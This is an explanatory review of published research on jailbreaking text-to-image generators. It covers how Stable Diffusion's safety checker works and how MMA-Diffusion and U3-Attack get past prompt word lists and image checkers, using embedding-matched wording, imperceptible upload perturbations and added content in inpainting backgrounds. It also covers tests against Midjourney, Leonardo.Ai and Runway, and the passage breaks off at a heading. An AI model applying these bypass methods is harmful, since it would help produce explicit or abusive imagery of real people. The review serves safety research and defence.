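# Attacks that evade prompt filters and image safety checkers at once

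## What do a prompt filter and a safety checker each examine?

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney make pictures from written descriptions. They can produce sexual, violent or hateful pictures, so the organisations that offer them usually use two safeguards. A prompt filter checks the user's text before the generator makes an image. A safety checker is a classifier that inspects the finished image and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Since 2023, security researchers have published a series of attacks that get past both. How much protection the safety checker adds to the prompt filter depends on how often both make the same mistake, which depends on what each one examines and how it reaches a decision.

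### One request, from text to picture

The pipeline is the chain of steps from request to delivered image. *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order as a prompt filter, then the generator, then a safety checker. Some developers also train the generator to suppress unsafe content.

Suppose a user asks for a street market at dusk. The prompt filter examines only these words, because no picture exists yet. If the filter accepts them, the generator turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image. Items with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Many generators create the embedding with CLIP, a model that places texts and images in the same embedding space, so a photograph of a cat lies near the caption "an image of a cat". The generator then starts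 with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding, until a picture remains.

The same prompt can produce many different pictures, depending on the starting noise, so a prompt filter's single decision applies to all of them. Some may be worse than the prompt suggests. *VBench++* (2024), a set of tests for video generators, includes a safety test partly because harmless-looking prompts can lead to unsafe content that nobody asked for.

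The safety checker examines the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's own checker receives the pixels but not the prompt. It can catch an unsafe picture that came from innocent words, which the prompt filter cannot do, but it misses any evidence in the words themselves. If a user states that a picture is meant to humiliate a named colleague, and the picture looks ordinary on its own, the checker has no reason to flag it.

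Many generators accept a picture as well as a text prompt. In image editing, the model alters the picture to follow an instruction, and in inpainting, it regenerates a marked region and leaves the rest unchanged. A text-only prompt filter does not examine the picture.

### Three kinds of prompt filter

The simplest prompt filter is a word list, which rejects any request that contains a listed term. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) found no public documentation of the filters at Midjourney or DALL-E, though Midjourney apparently blocks particular words. A list takes very little computation to run, and anyone can see why it refused a request. But it only matches strings of letters, so it misses a paraphrase or euphemism that expresses the same meaning in unlisted words. It also produces false alarms, which are harmless requests or images that a filter blocks. For example,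 it may reject a request for a picture of a chicken breast.

To build a trained classifier, developers collect texts labeled safe or unsafe and fit a model that scores new text. The filter blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold. What it misses depends heavily on the texts used to train it. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open red-teaming project that collected prompts for image generators, ran two such classifiers on its submissions. The first, the Perspective API, was trained on millions of comments from sites such as Wikipedia and The New York Times, and scores text for qualities like toxicity, insult and threat. The second was tuned on 19,604 Reddit posts. Both datasets consist of comments and posts that people wrote to one another, but an image prompt describes a scene, and it can describe an atrocity without using an insult. The comparison with human raters gave mixed results.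 In one part, the humans appeared more sensitive to context than the models, but they were less sensitive than the Reddit-trained classifier, even though they rated under a third of the submitted prompts as safe.

El Khader and colleagues tried to improve the training data for their own classifier. They gathered captions, image prompts, forum comments and film descriptions, then cut the collection to about 250,000 texts, 60% of them safe, because 575,000 captions about nudity would have swamped some 4,000 titles about gore. By their own measurements, the classifier beat four other filters by 8% in precision (the share of blocked items that were harmful) and 14% in recall (the share of harmful items caught, or one minus the miss rate).

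The third kind uses a general language model without training it on harmful prompts. El Khader and colleagues built one from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The filter gives the model the user's prompt and a statement that names a forbidden topic, and the model estimates the probability that the prompt implies the statement. One version blocks prompts above a probability of 0.95. A stricter version blocks them above 0.8, which catches more harmful prompts but raises more false alarms. A filter like this can recognise a paraphrase that a word list would miss, but it tests only for the topics it has been given.

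Language models can also measure perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a string of words is. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions high perplexity as a possible warning sign, because attack prompts generated by a program often contain rare or unnatural words. Fluent attack prompts don't show this sign.

El Khader and colleagues give two reasonable arguments for working on prompt filters. A prompt is short, so checking it probably takes less computation than checking an image, and the same filter can be used with a video generator without change. Even so, a prompt filter has to predict the image from the text.

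### The rule inside Stable Diffusion's checker

Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 with a built-in safety checker. Its code was public, but nobody had documented its logic. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out that logic from the version 1.4 code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

The checker passes the finished picture through CLIP, which produces an embedding of 768 numbers. It then compares this embedding with 17 stored ones, each made from a word or short phrase for an unwanted concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). If x is the picture's embedding, cᵢ is the embedding of the i-th concept and tᵢ is that concept's threshold, the checker blocks the picture when cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one i, and the user gets a black image.

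An invented example with three concepts, on roughly the scale of the real thresholds, shows how the rule behaves.

| Concept | Threshold | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.185 | 0.195 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Picture 1 passes because each of its similarities is below the threshold for that concept. The checker blacks out Picture 2 because its similarity to concept B exceeds the threshold, even though its average similarity to the unwanted concepts is lower than Picture 1's (0.108 against 0.178). The checker tests each concept separately, so a picture can come close to every concept on the list and still pass.

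The checker also stores embeddings for three "special care" concepts, which represent depictions of children. When a picture is close to one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. In the example, the threshold for B would fall to 0.18, and the checker would also black out Picture 1, which scores 0.185. Some papers give the total as 20 concepts, presumably by adding these three to the 17.

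El Khader and colleagues class the checker as "text-image-based", which can mislead because the "text" is the stored list of concepts, not the user's prompt.

The checker summarises the whole picture in a single embedding. Rando and colleagues showed that if explicit content fills one part of a crowded scene, the rest of the scene moves the embedding away from the stored concept. With one description of such a scene, explicit pictures passed the checker about half the time. Rando and colleagues suggested checking parts of a picture separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

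The same geometry produces false alarms. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the stored concepts, which no one had checked for.

### What the built-in checker covered in 2022

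The developers had published the 17 embeddings without the words they encode. Rando and colleagues ran a large vocabulary through CLIP, looked for exact matches, and identified 15 of the words. They came close on the other two, and a list later found in another repository confirmed their findings.

All 17 concepts concern nudity or sexual content. None covers violence, gore or other disturbing material, and such pictures passed the checker easily. Violent pictures of children passed too, because the special-care rule tightens thresholds only for sexual concepts. When told, the developers acknowledged that the checker was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit language.

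That was version 1.4, four years ago, but the finding still matters because researchers still use the checker. Liu and colleagues used it as the image-side filter in their tests, and Shi and colleagues included a CLIP-based checker of this type among their three targets in 2026. Liu and colleagues drew their 200 test prompts from collections that include violence, gore, politics and discrimination as well as sexual content. When a violent picture gets past a checker that lists only sexual concepts, the attack hasn't overcome any check, because the checker doesn't look for violence. The gap is a real problem for anyone who relies on the checker, but getting through it is weak evidence of an attack's strength.

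### Other ways to examine a picture

A whole-image classifier labels a picture safe or unsafe using patterns it learned from labelled examples, rather than a list of concepts. Shi and colleagues tested one that uses a vision transformer, a common type of image model.

A region detector looks for specific things in an image and locates them. The usual example, notai-tech's *NudeNet*, returns a list of body regions, each with a score and a box that marks its position. Its 18 labels include faces, feet, and both covered and exposed body parts, so the operator has to decide which labels, at which scores, should block a picture. Because it works region by region, a crowded background should dilute its result less than that of a checker that scores the whole picture. It has no labels for wounds or hateful symbols. Two papers that report "NudeNet" results may have used different tools, because some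 studies run the detector and others run a separate NudeNet classifier that gives one result for the whole picture.

Q16 was originally meant to help people document large image collections. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, named it after a question in a standard form that asks whether a dataset contains material that might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. They learned two embeddings from the clearly bad and clearly good pictures in a set of 2,941 photographs, which 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Q16 assigns a new picture to whichever embedding is nearer. The best version reached 96.3% accuracy on that set, which probably overstates its accuracy, since pictures with middling ratings counted as neither class. They set it to flag generously because a person would review the results, and it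 marked some 40,000 of the about 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet. They also warned that what Q16 marks as "inappropriate" reflects the people who rated the photographs and the data behind CLIP.

MHSC, the multi-headed safety classifier, comes from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023). It feeds a picture's CLIP embedding into five small classifiers, one each for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. Its training set had 800 pictures, all from image generators.

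*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared these tools on about 10,000 pictures that three of the researchers had labelled by hand. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses harmful pictures or flags harmless ones. The table gives the results for AI-generated pictures. A dash means the tool does not claim to cover that category.

| Tool | Sexual | Violence | Hate |
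|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.727 | – | – |
| NudeNet (classifier) | 0.596 | – | – |
| Q16 | – | 0.612 | 0.336 |
| MHSC | 0.815 | 0.533 | 0.225 |

On real photographs, Stable Diffusion's checker did better on sexual content, at 0.833, and MHSC did worse, at 0.692, which fits MHSC's training on generated pictures. None of the tools is reliable on hate. Across real and generated pictures, Q16 missed 31% of the hateful ones and flagged 17% of the safe ones in that category. Agreement among the three human labellers was only moderate, so the labels are also open to dispute. GPT-4V, a large general-purpose model of the time, scored higher overall than the small classifiers but took about 50 minutes and $20 to label a thousand pictures.

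These weaknesses also affect evaluation, because researchers use the same tools to decide whether an attack worked. A study may produce thousands of pictures, so a classifier usually judges whether the ones that got through are harmful. Liu and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's checker in the pipeline and used Q16 and MHSC to judge the output. *VBench++* uses Stable Diffusion's checker, NudeNet and Q16 as judges, and counts a video frame as unsafe if any of the three flags it. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) still uses the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier as a second judge alongside a moderation service, and finds the same pattern with both. Stable Diffusion's checker, Q16 and MHSC are all built on CLIP, so a harmful picture that CLIP represents badly may get past both the checker and the judge, and the study will record it as harmless.

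### Access, bypass and success

Attacks differ in what the attacker can observe. With white-box access, the attacker can see a filter's internals, such as its scores and thresholds, and compute how a small change to the input would move the score. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the filter's decisions. According to Shi and colleagues, MMA-Diffusion, an early attack on both filters, needed white-box access to the safety checker for its image-based part. Transfer, where an attack built against one model or filter succeeds on another, falls between the two kinds of access. CLIP is free to download, so an attacker can practise on a local copy and hope that the real filter behaves similarly.

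White-box access to Stable Diffusion's checker is easy to get because the code is public. But people who run the model on their own machines don't need an attack, because they can leave the checker out. Filters protect hosted services, where the operator controls the pipeline, so black-box access is the realistic assumption there. The black-box label still needs checking in each paper. Liu and colleagues call their attack black-box, but it uses the checker's numerical scores, which a service that returns only a black picture would not reveal.

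Studies also differ in what they count. The bypass rate is the share of attempts that a filter lets through, whether or not the result is harmful. The attack success rate, or ASR-N, is the share of attempts in which at least one of N generated images passes the filters in the test and is judged harmful. A request can pass both filters because it has lost its harmful meaning. One method that Liu and colleagues tested splits a forbidden request into innocent-sounding descriptions. It got 98.5% of its prompts past Detoxify, a trained text classifier, and 59.5% of its images past Stable Diffusion's checker. Its ASR-1 was 15.5% with Q16 as the judge and 4.5% with MHSC.

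The number of images generated per prompt (N) affects the measured success rate as much as the choice of judge does. With the same two filters in place and Q16 as the judge, the success rate of Liu and colleagues' own attack rose from 22.0% with one image per prompt to 52.5% with four. With MHSC as the judge, the rate for the same four images was 31.0%.

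## What did MMA-Diffusion show about beating both filters together?

Before late 2023, most published attacks on image generators changed only the prompt, and many aimed to degrade a picture or remove an object from it. In *MMA-Diffusion*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to get a harmful picture that matched a specific request out of a pipeline with both a prompt filter and a safety checker. They knew of no earlier attack that did this, and several later studies have rerun their attack for comparison.

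### A separate change for each filter

The attacker starts with a plain description of the picture they want, then alters the wording to get past the prompt filter. When the task is image editing, the attacker also slightly alters the input picture to get past the safety checker.

The altered wording works because a word list matches letters, while the generator uses the prompt's embedding. Many strings, including some that look like nonsense to a person, have embeddings close to that of the forbidden request. Yang and colleagues used a program to find wording that contained no listed word but had nearly the same embedding as the original request, so it passed the list and gave the generator nearly the same instruction.

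The altered picture works because the result of an edit depends partly on the picture the user uploads. A change to the upload too small for a person to notice can carry through the generator and shift the embedding of the result. The result only has to fall just below each of the checker's thresholds to pass, and it can still look explicit to a person.

Each change targets a different filter. The word list isn't applied to the uploaded picture, and Yang and colleagues did not design the altered wording to fool the checker. They proposed using the altered wording alone against a service with only a prompt filter, the altered picture alone against a service with only a checker, and both against a service with both. The combined test is therefore a fairly narrow test of whether the two changes interfere with each other. For instance, the garbled wording might make the edit less accurate or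 push the result back over a checker threshold.

### What the attacker knew

Yang and colleagues assumed that the prompt filter was a word list. According to the supplement to *MMA-Diffusion* (2024), the filter in the tests on open models used the same list that the program had to avoid, so the altered prompts were almost guaranteed to pass. These tests can measure whether a request keeps its meaning without its forbidden words, but not how well a word list works when the attacker has to guess its contents.

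Shi and colleagues note that the altered wording has high perplexity, so a perplexity filter might have caught many of the prompts, but the pipeline didn't have one.

The attacker needed white-box access to the checker to make the altered picture, and a copy of the generator to test edits on. A hosted service might hide both, but an operator who installs the public generator and checker unchanged gives the attacker much the same knowledge. The results against the built-in checker are best read as a worst case for the defender.

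### The editing test

Yang and colleagues tested the altered pictures on inpainting, with nudity as the harmful content. To avoid using real people, they took synthetic portraits from Midjourney's gallery and marked the region for Stable Diffusion to regenerate. They first confirmed that the built-in checker blocked edits of the unaltered portraits. Then they altered the portraits and generated four images from each. Human evaluators judged whether the images that passed the checker were harmful.

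MMA-Diffusion ran the test with plain wording and no prompt filter, then again with altered wording that also had to pass the word list. It also tried the altered pictures against MHSC and Q16 without adapting them to either. The table gives the ASR-4 for each combination.

| Safety checker | Plain wording, no prompt filter | Altered wording, word list in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker (internals known) | 88.52% | 85.48% |
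| MHSC (no adaptation) | 30.91% | 29.09% |
| Q16 (no adaptation) | 20.00% | 20.00% |

Adding the word list to the built-in checker lowered the attack's success rate by about 3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues report using 60 images, but the percentages fit 54 successes out of 61 without the word list and 53 out of 62 with it. With samples this small, a 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 9. The test gives no evidence that the word list made the attack harder, but it is too small to rule out a modest effect.

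The attack also didn't depend much on having four chances. With one image per attempt, the success rates were 78.69% with plain wording and 75.52% with altered wording, so an attacker who knew both filters could usually beat them together on the first image. This is the study's main result, and it is convincing for the pipeline tested. The checker blocked the ordinary edits but let most of them through after the attacker changed the uploaded image in a way people could not see.

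### Did the pictures also fool other checkers?

The results for MHSC and Q16 are closer to what an attacker would face at a hosted service with a hidden checker. Both blocked most of the pictures that had passed the built-in checker. Q16 blocked four attempts in five, even though Qu and colleagues found that sexual content lies outside its scope. The plain-wording percentages are consistent with 17 successes out of 55 for MHSC and 11 for Q16. The table above follows the paper's table, but the paper's text swaps the two figures, giving 30% for Q16 and 20% for MHSC.

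Even these lower figures may overstate the transfer, because some of the pictures would probably have passed MHSC or Q16 without any alteration. *Unsafe Diffusion* gives a rough baseline from its test on labelled pictures with no attack, in which MHSC missed 22% of the unsafe ones and Q16 missed 27%. The fairest comparison is with the success rates for a single image in the editing test, which were 23.64% for MHSC and 15.45% for Q16. Neither is clearly higher than the checker's ordinary miss rate.

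The comparison is loose because the pictures in *Unsafe Diffusion* covered five kinds of harmful content, and the success rates in the editing test count an image as a failure if people judged it harmless, even if it passed the checker. Still, it is quite possible that the alterations had no effect on the two other checkers, MHSC and Q16. Yang and colleagues could have settled this by running the unaltered edits through both, but they report that control only for the built-in checker.

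The low transfer is encouraging for defenders and a little surprising, since all three checkers are built on CLIP. One likely reason is that the attack aimed only to push each result below one set of thresholds. An image that falls just below them can still be far inside the region that another classifier treats as unsafe. Operators may therefore gain some protection by replacing the public checker with a different one, even one also built on CLIP. An attack designed to beat several checkers at once might do better, but this study did not try that.

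### Altered wording without an input picture

The tests of altered wording alone were much larger. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 captions with an automatic score above 0.99 for adult content from LAION-COCO, a collection of image captions. They kept only captions that triggered Stable Diffusion's checker as written and stopped triggering it after they deleted the listed words. This helps show that a harmful picture came from the attack and not from the rest of the caption. It also means that the harmful meaning of the sampled requests depended on a few listed words, so the results may not carry over to requests that were indirect from the start.

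MMA-Diffusion developed its prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with white-box access, and then reused them on two other generators, SDXL and SLD. SDXL is a later Stable Diffusion model with a different design. SLD, or Safe Latent Diffusion, is a version of Stable Diffusion that steers each picture away from a fixed set of unwanted concepts during generation. The table gives the ASR-4 according to three judges.

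| Generator | Q16 as judge | MHSC as judge | Stable Diffusion's checker as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 84.90% | 84.80% | 80.40% |
| SDXL | 76.30% | 71.70% | 73.10% |
| SLD | 75.60% | 78.70% | 75.90% |

The average for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 83.37%, which the paper presents as the attack's success rate. This figure does not measure success against both filters, because no safety checker blocked anything in this test. The three classifiers were used only to judge whether the pictures were harmful. When Stable Diffusion's checker flagged a picture, that counted as a success for the attack, whereas in a working pipeline the user would have received a black image. The 80.40% in the last column therefore favours the defender, since it means that the checker recognised at least one of the four pictures for most of the prompts.

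The checker would not have caught everything, however. With one image per prompt, MHSC flagged 75.10% of the pictures and Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 54.20%. If both classified the same pictures, MHSC flagged at least 20.9% that the checker did not, so roughly a fifth of the pictures might have been harmful and still passed both filters with no altered upload. The true figure could be lower, because MHSC also flags some safe pictures (13% of those it flagged in *Unsafe Diffusion*). But the estimate suggests that altered wording alone can sometimes beat both filters, because the checker misses some of the harmful pictures that the generator produces.

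The transfer to SDXL and SLD is stronger evidence than the transfer between checkers, because the sample was far larger and the rates stayed above 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest that text encoders, the parts of generators that turn prompts into embeddings, learn similar representations from similar data even when their designs differ. They attribute the result on SLD to its reliance on a fixed set of sensitive words, many of which the altered prompts avoided. If so, SLD had much the same weakness as the word list, and combining the two would protect an operator less than it might seem.

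The paper's comparison with other attacks is less reliable. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 1,000 human-written prompts with sexual themes reached an average ASR-4 of 61.27%, though they did not aim at a particular picture. The three automated attacks did worse, but they were designed to disrupt pictures and had no good way to avoid listed words. The SDXL figures for all four comparison methods also look wrong. Each ASR-4 equals 4/25 of the figure that the supplement gives for an open version of DALL-E 2 with 25 images per prompt, and the figures for one image per prompt are identical for the two generators. This looks like a mix-up between two sets of results. It does not affect MMA-Diffusion's own success rates, which differ between the two generators, but it makes the size of MMA-Diffusion's lead on SDXL unreliable.

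In the supplement, Yang and colleagues also test a simple defence, in which a language model removes special characters and words that are not in the dictionary. They report that 870 of 1,000 altered prompts still produced harmful pictures after this cleaning, so the odd-looking fragments were not essential. This defence passes the repaired prompt on to the generator. A filter could instead refuse prompts that need so much repair, but they did not test this.

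### Why 3.96% and 83.33% can both be right

The last tests used two commercial services, Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai, whose filters were hidden. Yang and colleagues took 30 requests from *Unsafe Diffusion* as targets and sorted them into six themes. For each target they produced ten altered prompts, 300 in all, and submitted them without an input picture. An altered prompt succeeded if it got past the service's moderation and human evaluators found that the resulting image was good quality and matched the target.

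In the table, "passed" is the bypass rate, and "succeeded" is the share of all submitted prompts that passed and produced the intended picture in at least one of four images.

| Theme | Prompts | Midjourney: passed | Midjourney: succeeded | Leonardo.Ai: passed | Leonardo.Ai: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50 | 22.00% | 3.96% | 64.00% | 38.00% |
| Gore | 30 | 55.33% | 27.67% | 100% | 86.67% |
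| Horror | 90 | 70.00% | 41.11% | 100% | 85.56% |
| Racism | 30 | 63.33% | 10.00% | 100% | 73.33% |
| Politics | 50 | 66.00% | 42.00% | 100% | 88.00% |
| Notable people | 50 | 100% | 48.57% | 100% | 58.00% |

On Midjourney, 11 of the 50 adult-themed prompts passed. About two of those 11 (18%) succeeded, for an overall rate of 3.96%. Yet Yang and colleagues also report success rates of 83.33% on Midjourney and 90.00% on Leonardo.Ai.

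The higher figures count targets instead of prompts, and they cover all six themes. An attack on a target counted as successful if any of the target's ten altered prompts succeeded, so 83.33% means success on 25 of the 30 targets. Across the six themes, about 96 of the 300 prompts succeeded on Midjourney. That averages a little over three per target, so it is unsurprising that most targets had at least one success.

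Only two adult prompts succeeded against Midjourney, so all ten tries failed for at least three of the five adult targets. Those three make up most of the five targets, across all content, for which every try failed. An attacker with ten tries per target therefore obtained one or two of the five sexual pictures. That is well below 83%, but also well above the 4% success rate per prompt, so an operator who looks only at the rate per prompt would underestimate what a persistent user can obtain.

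The mix of themes matters as much as the number of tries. Horror, politics and notable people account for 19 of the 30 targets. Midjourney let through every prompt about notable people, and Yang and colleagues concluded that it had no defence in that category. They also concluded that Leonardo.Ai's prompt filter checked only for explicit content, since it let through every prompt in the other five themes. Successes in those themes suggest a gap in what the filters cover more than a strong attack, as with violent pictures and Stable Diffusion's built-in checker. Yang and colleagues report that Midjourney rejected prompts with sensitive words outright, but they give no success rate for the 30 original requests, so it is hard to tell how many needed an attack.

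Many failures happened because the altered wording had lost part of the request, not because of moderation. Prompts about notable people could not use the person's name, and the generator often drew someone associated with them instead, such as Barack Obama in place of Joe Biden. In the racism theme, nearly two thirds of the prompts passed Midjourney's prompt filter but only 10% succeeded, and the supplement shows pictures that failed because they did not convey the intended idea. A hidden image check could also have blocked some pictures after their prompts passed, and the published figures do not separate those cases from lost meaning.

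The percentages are also approximate. A bypass rate of 55.33% would mean 16.6 of the 30 gore prompts, which is impossible, and the text rounds it to 55%. Yang and colleagues list access dates of September 2023 for Midjourney and November 2023 for Leonardo.Ai, and the *MMA-Diffusion* preprint appeared at the end of that November. Both services have probably changed a good deal since then.

### Stronger prompt filters and hidden checkers

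The commercial tests suggest that a better prompt filter would have changed the combined result. Altered prompts avoided the known word list by design, but only 64% of the adult-themed ones passed on Leonardo.Ai and 22% on Midjourney. These rates are not strictly comparable with the editing test, which used different prompts, but a drop to 22% is much larger than the 3 points by which the word list reduced the attack's success rate there. The conclusion that a prompt filter adds almost nothing to a safety checker applies to a filter whose contents the attacker already has.

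Yang and colleagues did not test a trained classifier or a language model as the prompt filter for Stable Diffusion, so their results don't show how often an altered prompt would get past one and still steer an edit successfully. *AEIOU* (2024), which proposes a defence against harmful prompts, distinguishes attacks like MMA-Diffusion, which work on the text encoder's internal representations, from attacks that search for alternative words. It warns that resistance to one type may not carry over to the other.

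The study gives two separate figures relevant to an operator with a hidden prompt filter and an unfamiliar image checker. Midjourney's moderation passed 22% of the adult-themed prompts, and the unfamiliar checkers failed on 20% to 31% of the altered pictures. The figures come from different systems, and Yang and colleagues did not test the same attempts against both a hidden prompt filter and a hidden image checker. Their results therefore do not show whether prompts that get past the filter tend to produce pictures that get past the checker.

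## Why are image editing and inpainting harder to filter than text-to-image generation?

Developers designed the usual prompt filter and safety checker for text-only requests. When the user also uploads a picture, a text-only prompt filter examines just part of the request, and the safety checker has to classify a result that may still contain most of the upload. MMA-Diffusion evaded a working safety checker in an editing test where the attacker supplied both a picture and a prompt.

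### Half of the request is a picture

An instruction to improve a picture's quality is harmless as text, but the full request can be harmful depending on the picture. A text-only filter gives the same result for a holiday snapshot and a photograph of a beating.

Commercial editing systems take the picture into account somewhat, but less than the words. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, three asked for a change that would reduce harm, such as hiding sensitive content, and three were harmful. Because the instructions were the same, a difference in refusal rates between the two groups suggests that the system was responding to the pictures. The table shows the share of requests that two of the systems blocked.

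| System | Harmful instruction, any picture | Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | Neutral instruction, safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT | 81.6% | 22.4% | 6.8% |

With a neutral instruction, an unsafe picture raised the block rate by about 14 percentage points on Gemini and 16 on GPT, so "vision-blind" is a slight overstatement. With a harmful instruction, the picture changed the rate by less than half a point. The difference was largest for sexual pictures, where Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe pictures and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones. Yang, Wu and colleagues suggest that years of work on nudity detection explain this.

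Even the text filtering looked crude in places. GPT blocked every request containing one of the harmful instructions but allowed a third of those containing another, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave the two instructions the same score. A trigger word in the first instruction could plausibly explain the difference.

These figures count decisions rather than harmful pictures. Some of the neutral edits that went through were not mistakes, since a newspaper may have good reason to brighten a photograph of a riot. Gemini and GPT also blocked about a fifth of the harm-reducing edits to unsafe pictures, which a provider should want to allow. Google and OpenAI have since released newer image models.

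An uploaded image can itself contain the request, as in the attacks that *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) examines. The paper also argues that a flat list of forbidden subjects describes the risks of editing poorly, because an edit can combine changes to objects, regions, colours and lettering.

### Pictures of real people

Image editing can start from a photograph of a real person who never agreed to it, whereas a text-to-image model usually invents the people it draws. At the end of December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gained a feature that let users of the social network X alter pictures, and they could undress the people in them with simple text requests, according to eNCA's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*.

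The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the nonprofit extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that the sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the total number of such images. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* notes that the definition of sexualised images included underwear and swimwear, so the 3 million covers much more than nudity.

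The users in these reports asked openly for what they wanted and got it, so the episode is poor evidence about attacks on filters. But it shows a harm that is hard to detect by checking only the finished picture. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be her own beach photograph or an altered version of one taken at work, and the two can look alike. On 14 January, X announced that the feature would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. To enforce a rule like that, a service has to know whether the person is real and what the original picture showed.

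### What the unedited region does to the verdict

Inpainting leaves everything outside the marked region almost unchanged, so the user controls much of the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's checker still classifies the image as a whole. Rando and colleagues got crowded scenes past it using only text prompts, and with inpainting the user can upload the scene directly.

Suppose a checker blocks any image that scores above 0.20 for a concept (the numbers here are invented). If the redrawn region would score 0.26 by itself, the whole picture might score 0.22 with one background and 0.19 with another. The checker would block the first picture and pass the second, though the harmful part is identical in both.

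*Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. Its U3-Attack adds the same content to the unedited region of every picture, and also alters the wording when there is a prompt filter. The attack assumes white-box access to one safety checker but only black-box access to the generator. The main test used 61 inpainting cases, all requests for nudity, with picture-and-mask pairs from the MMA-Diffusion study. Yan and colleagues also reran MMA-Diffusion on these cases, and its results were slightly below the original ones.

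| Safety checker | U3-Attack: at least one of four images (ASR-4) | U3-Attack: all four images | MMA-Diffusion rerun: at least one of four (ASR-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker (internals known) | 98.4% | 95.1% | 83.6% |
| MHSC (no adaptation) | 54.1% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| Q16 (no adaptation) | 36.1% | 4.9% | 16.4% |

Against the known checker, U3-Attack succeeded in 60 of the 61 cases, while random content in the unedited region succeeded in 4. Random content therefore has little effect, but specific content in the unedited region can determine whether the whole image passes the checker.

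MHSC and Q16 resisted the attack better, especially per image. The average success rate for a single image was 32.8% against MHSC and 17.6% against Q16, so a service that returns four images per request loses much of the protection that an unfamiliar checker offers.

Those successes could come from the added content or from the checkers' ordinary misses. Classifiers, not people, determined whether the images were harmful, and they examined each one without the added content. If MHSC classified the images that had passed MHSC, the added content changed its output in every success. If another classifier was used, ordinary misses could account for some successes. Yan and colleagues name three classifiers but do not specify which one they used for each of these results. In the rerun, U3-Attack succeeded 33 times against MHSC and 22 times against Q16, while MMA-Diffusion succeeded 14 and 10 times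 on the same cases. Gaps of that size are unlikely to be chance, so some of the effect probably carries over to checkers the attacker hasn't seen.

The added content is visible and identical across uploads, so it should be easier to detect than MMA-Diffusion's imperceptible changes. A service could look for content that recurs in unrelated pictures, or slightly distort the unedited region before checking it. The generator already distorts that region by accident, which is partly why a preliminary version of the attack succeeded in only 13.1% of cases, but the final version worked despite the distortion. Yan and colleagues did not test any countermeasure to the added content.

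The same weakness could also be used to protect photographs from editing. *MIRAGE: Protecting against Malicious Image Editing via False Moderation* (2026), which is unrelated to the *Mirage* attack by Shi and colleagues, proposes altering personal photographs so that editing services misclassify them as forbidden content and refuse to edit them.

### The fourfold gain on Runway

Yan and colleagues also tested the 61 cases on Runway's commercial inpainting service, with both a prompt filter and a safety checker active. They report that U3-Attack succeeded about four times as often as MMA-Diffusion, and they give its lead in percentage points for each of three judges. The other columns follow from these figures.

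| Judge | U3-Attack (ASR-4) | Stated lead | Implied MMA-Diffusion rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 36.1% | 28 points | about 8% | about 4.5 |
| MHSC | 39.3% | 30 points | about 9% | about 4.2 |
| Q16 | 32.8% | 21 points | about 12% | about 2.8 |

"About four times" is fair for two judges and too high for the third. The ratios are imprecise because the implied rates correspond to only five to seven successes for MMA-Diffusion. With Stable Diffusion's checker as the judge, the 95% interval for the ratio is from a little under 2 to about 11. The claim doesn't hold for the open-source tests, where the ratio was about 1.2 against the known checker and a little over 2 against the other two.

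The success rate itself probably matters more to an operator. About a third of the cases got past both of Runway's filters, even though the attacker did not know how the filters worked. It is hard to say how much the unedited region contributed, because the two attacks differ in their wording as well as their pictures. Yan and colleagues credit both changes, but they did not test either one alone on the inpainting service, and they do not report which filter stopped the failed attempts.

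### Several edits that each look harmless

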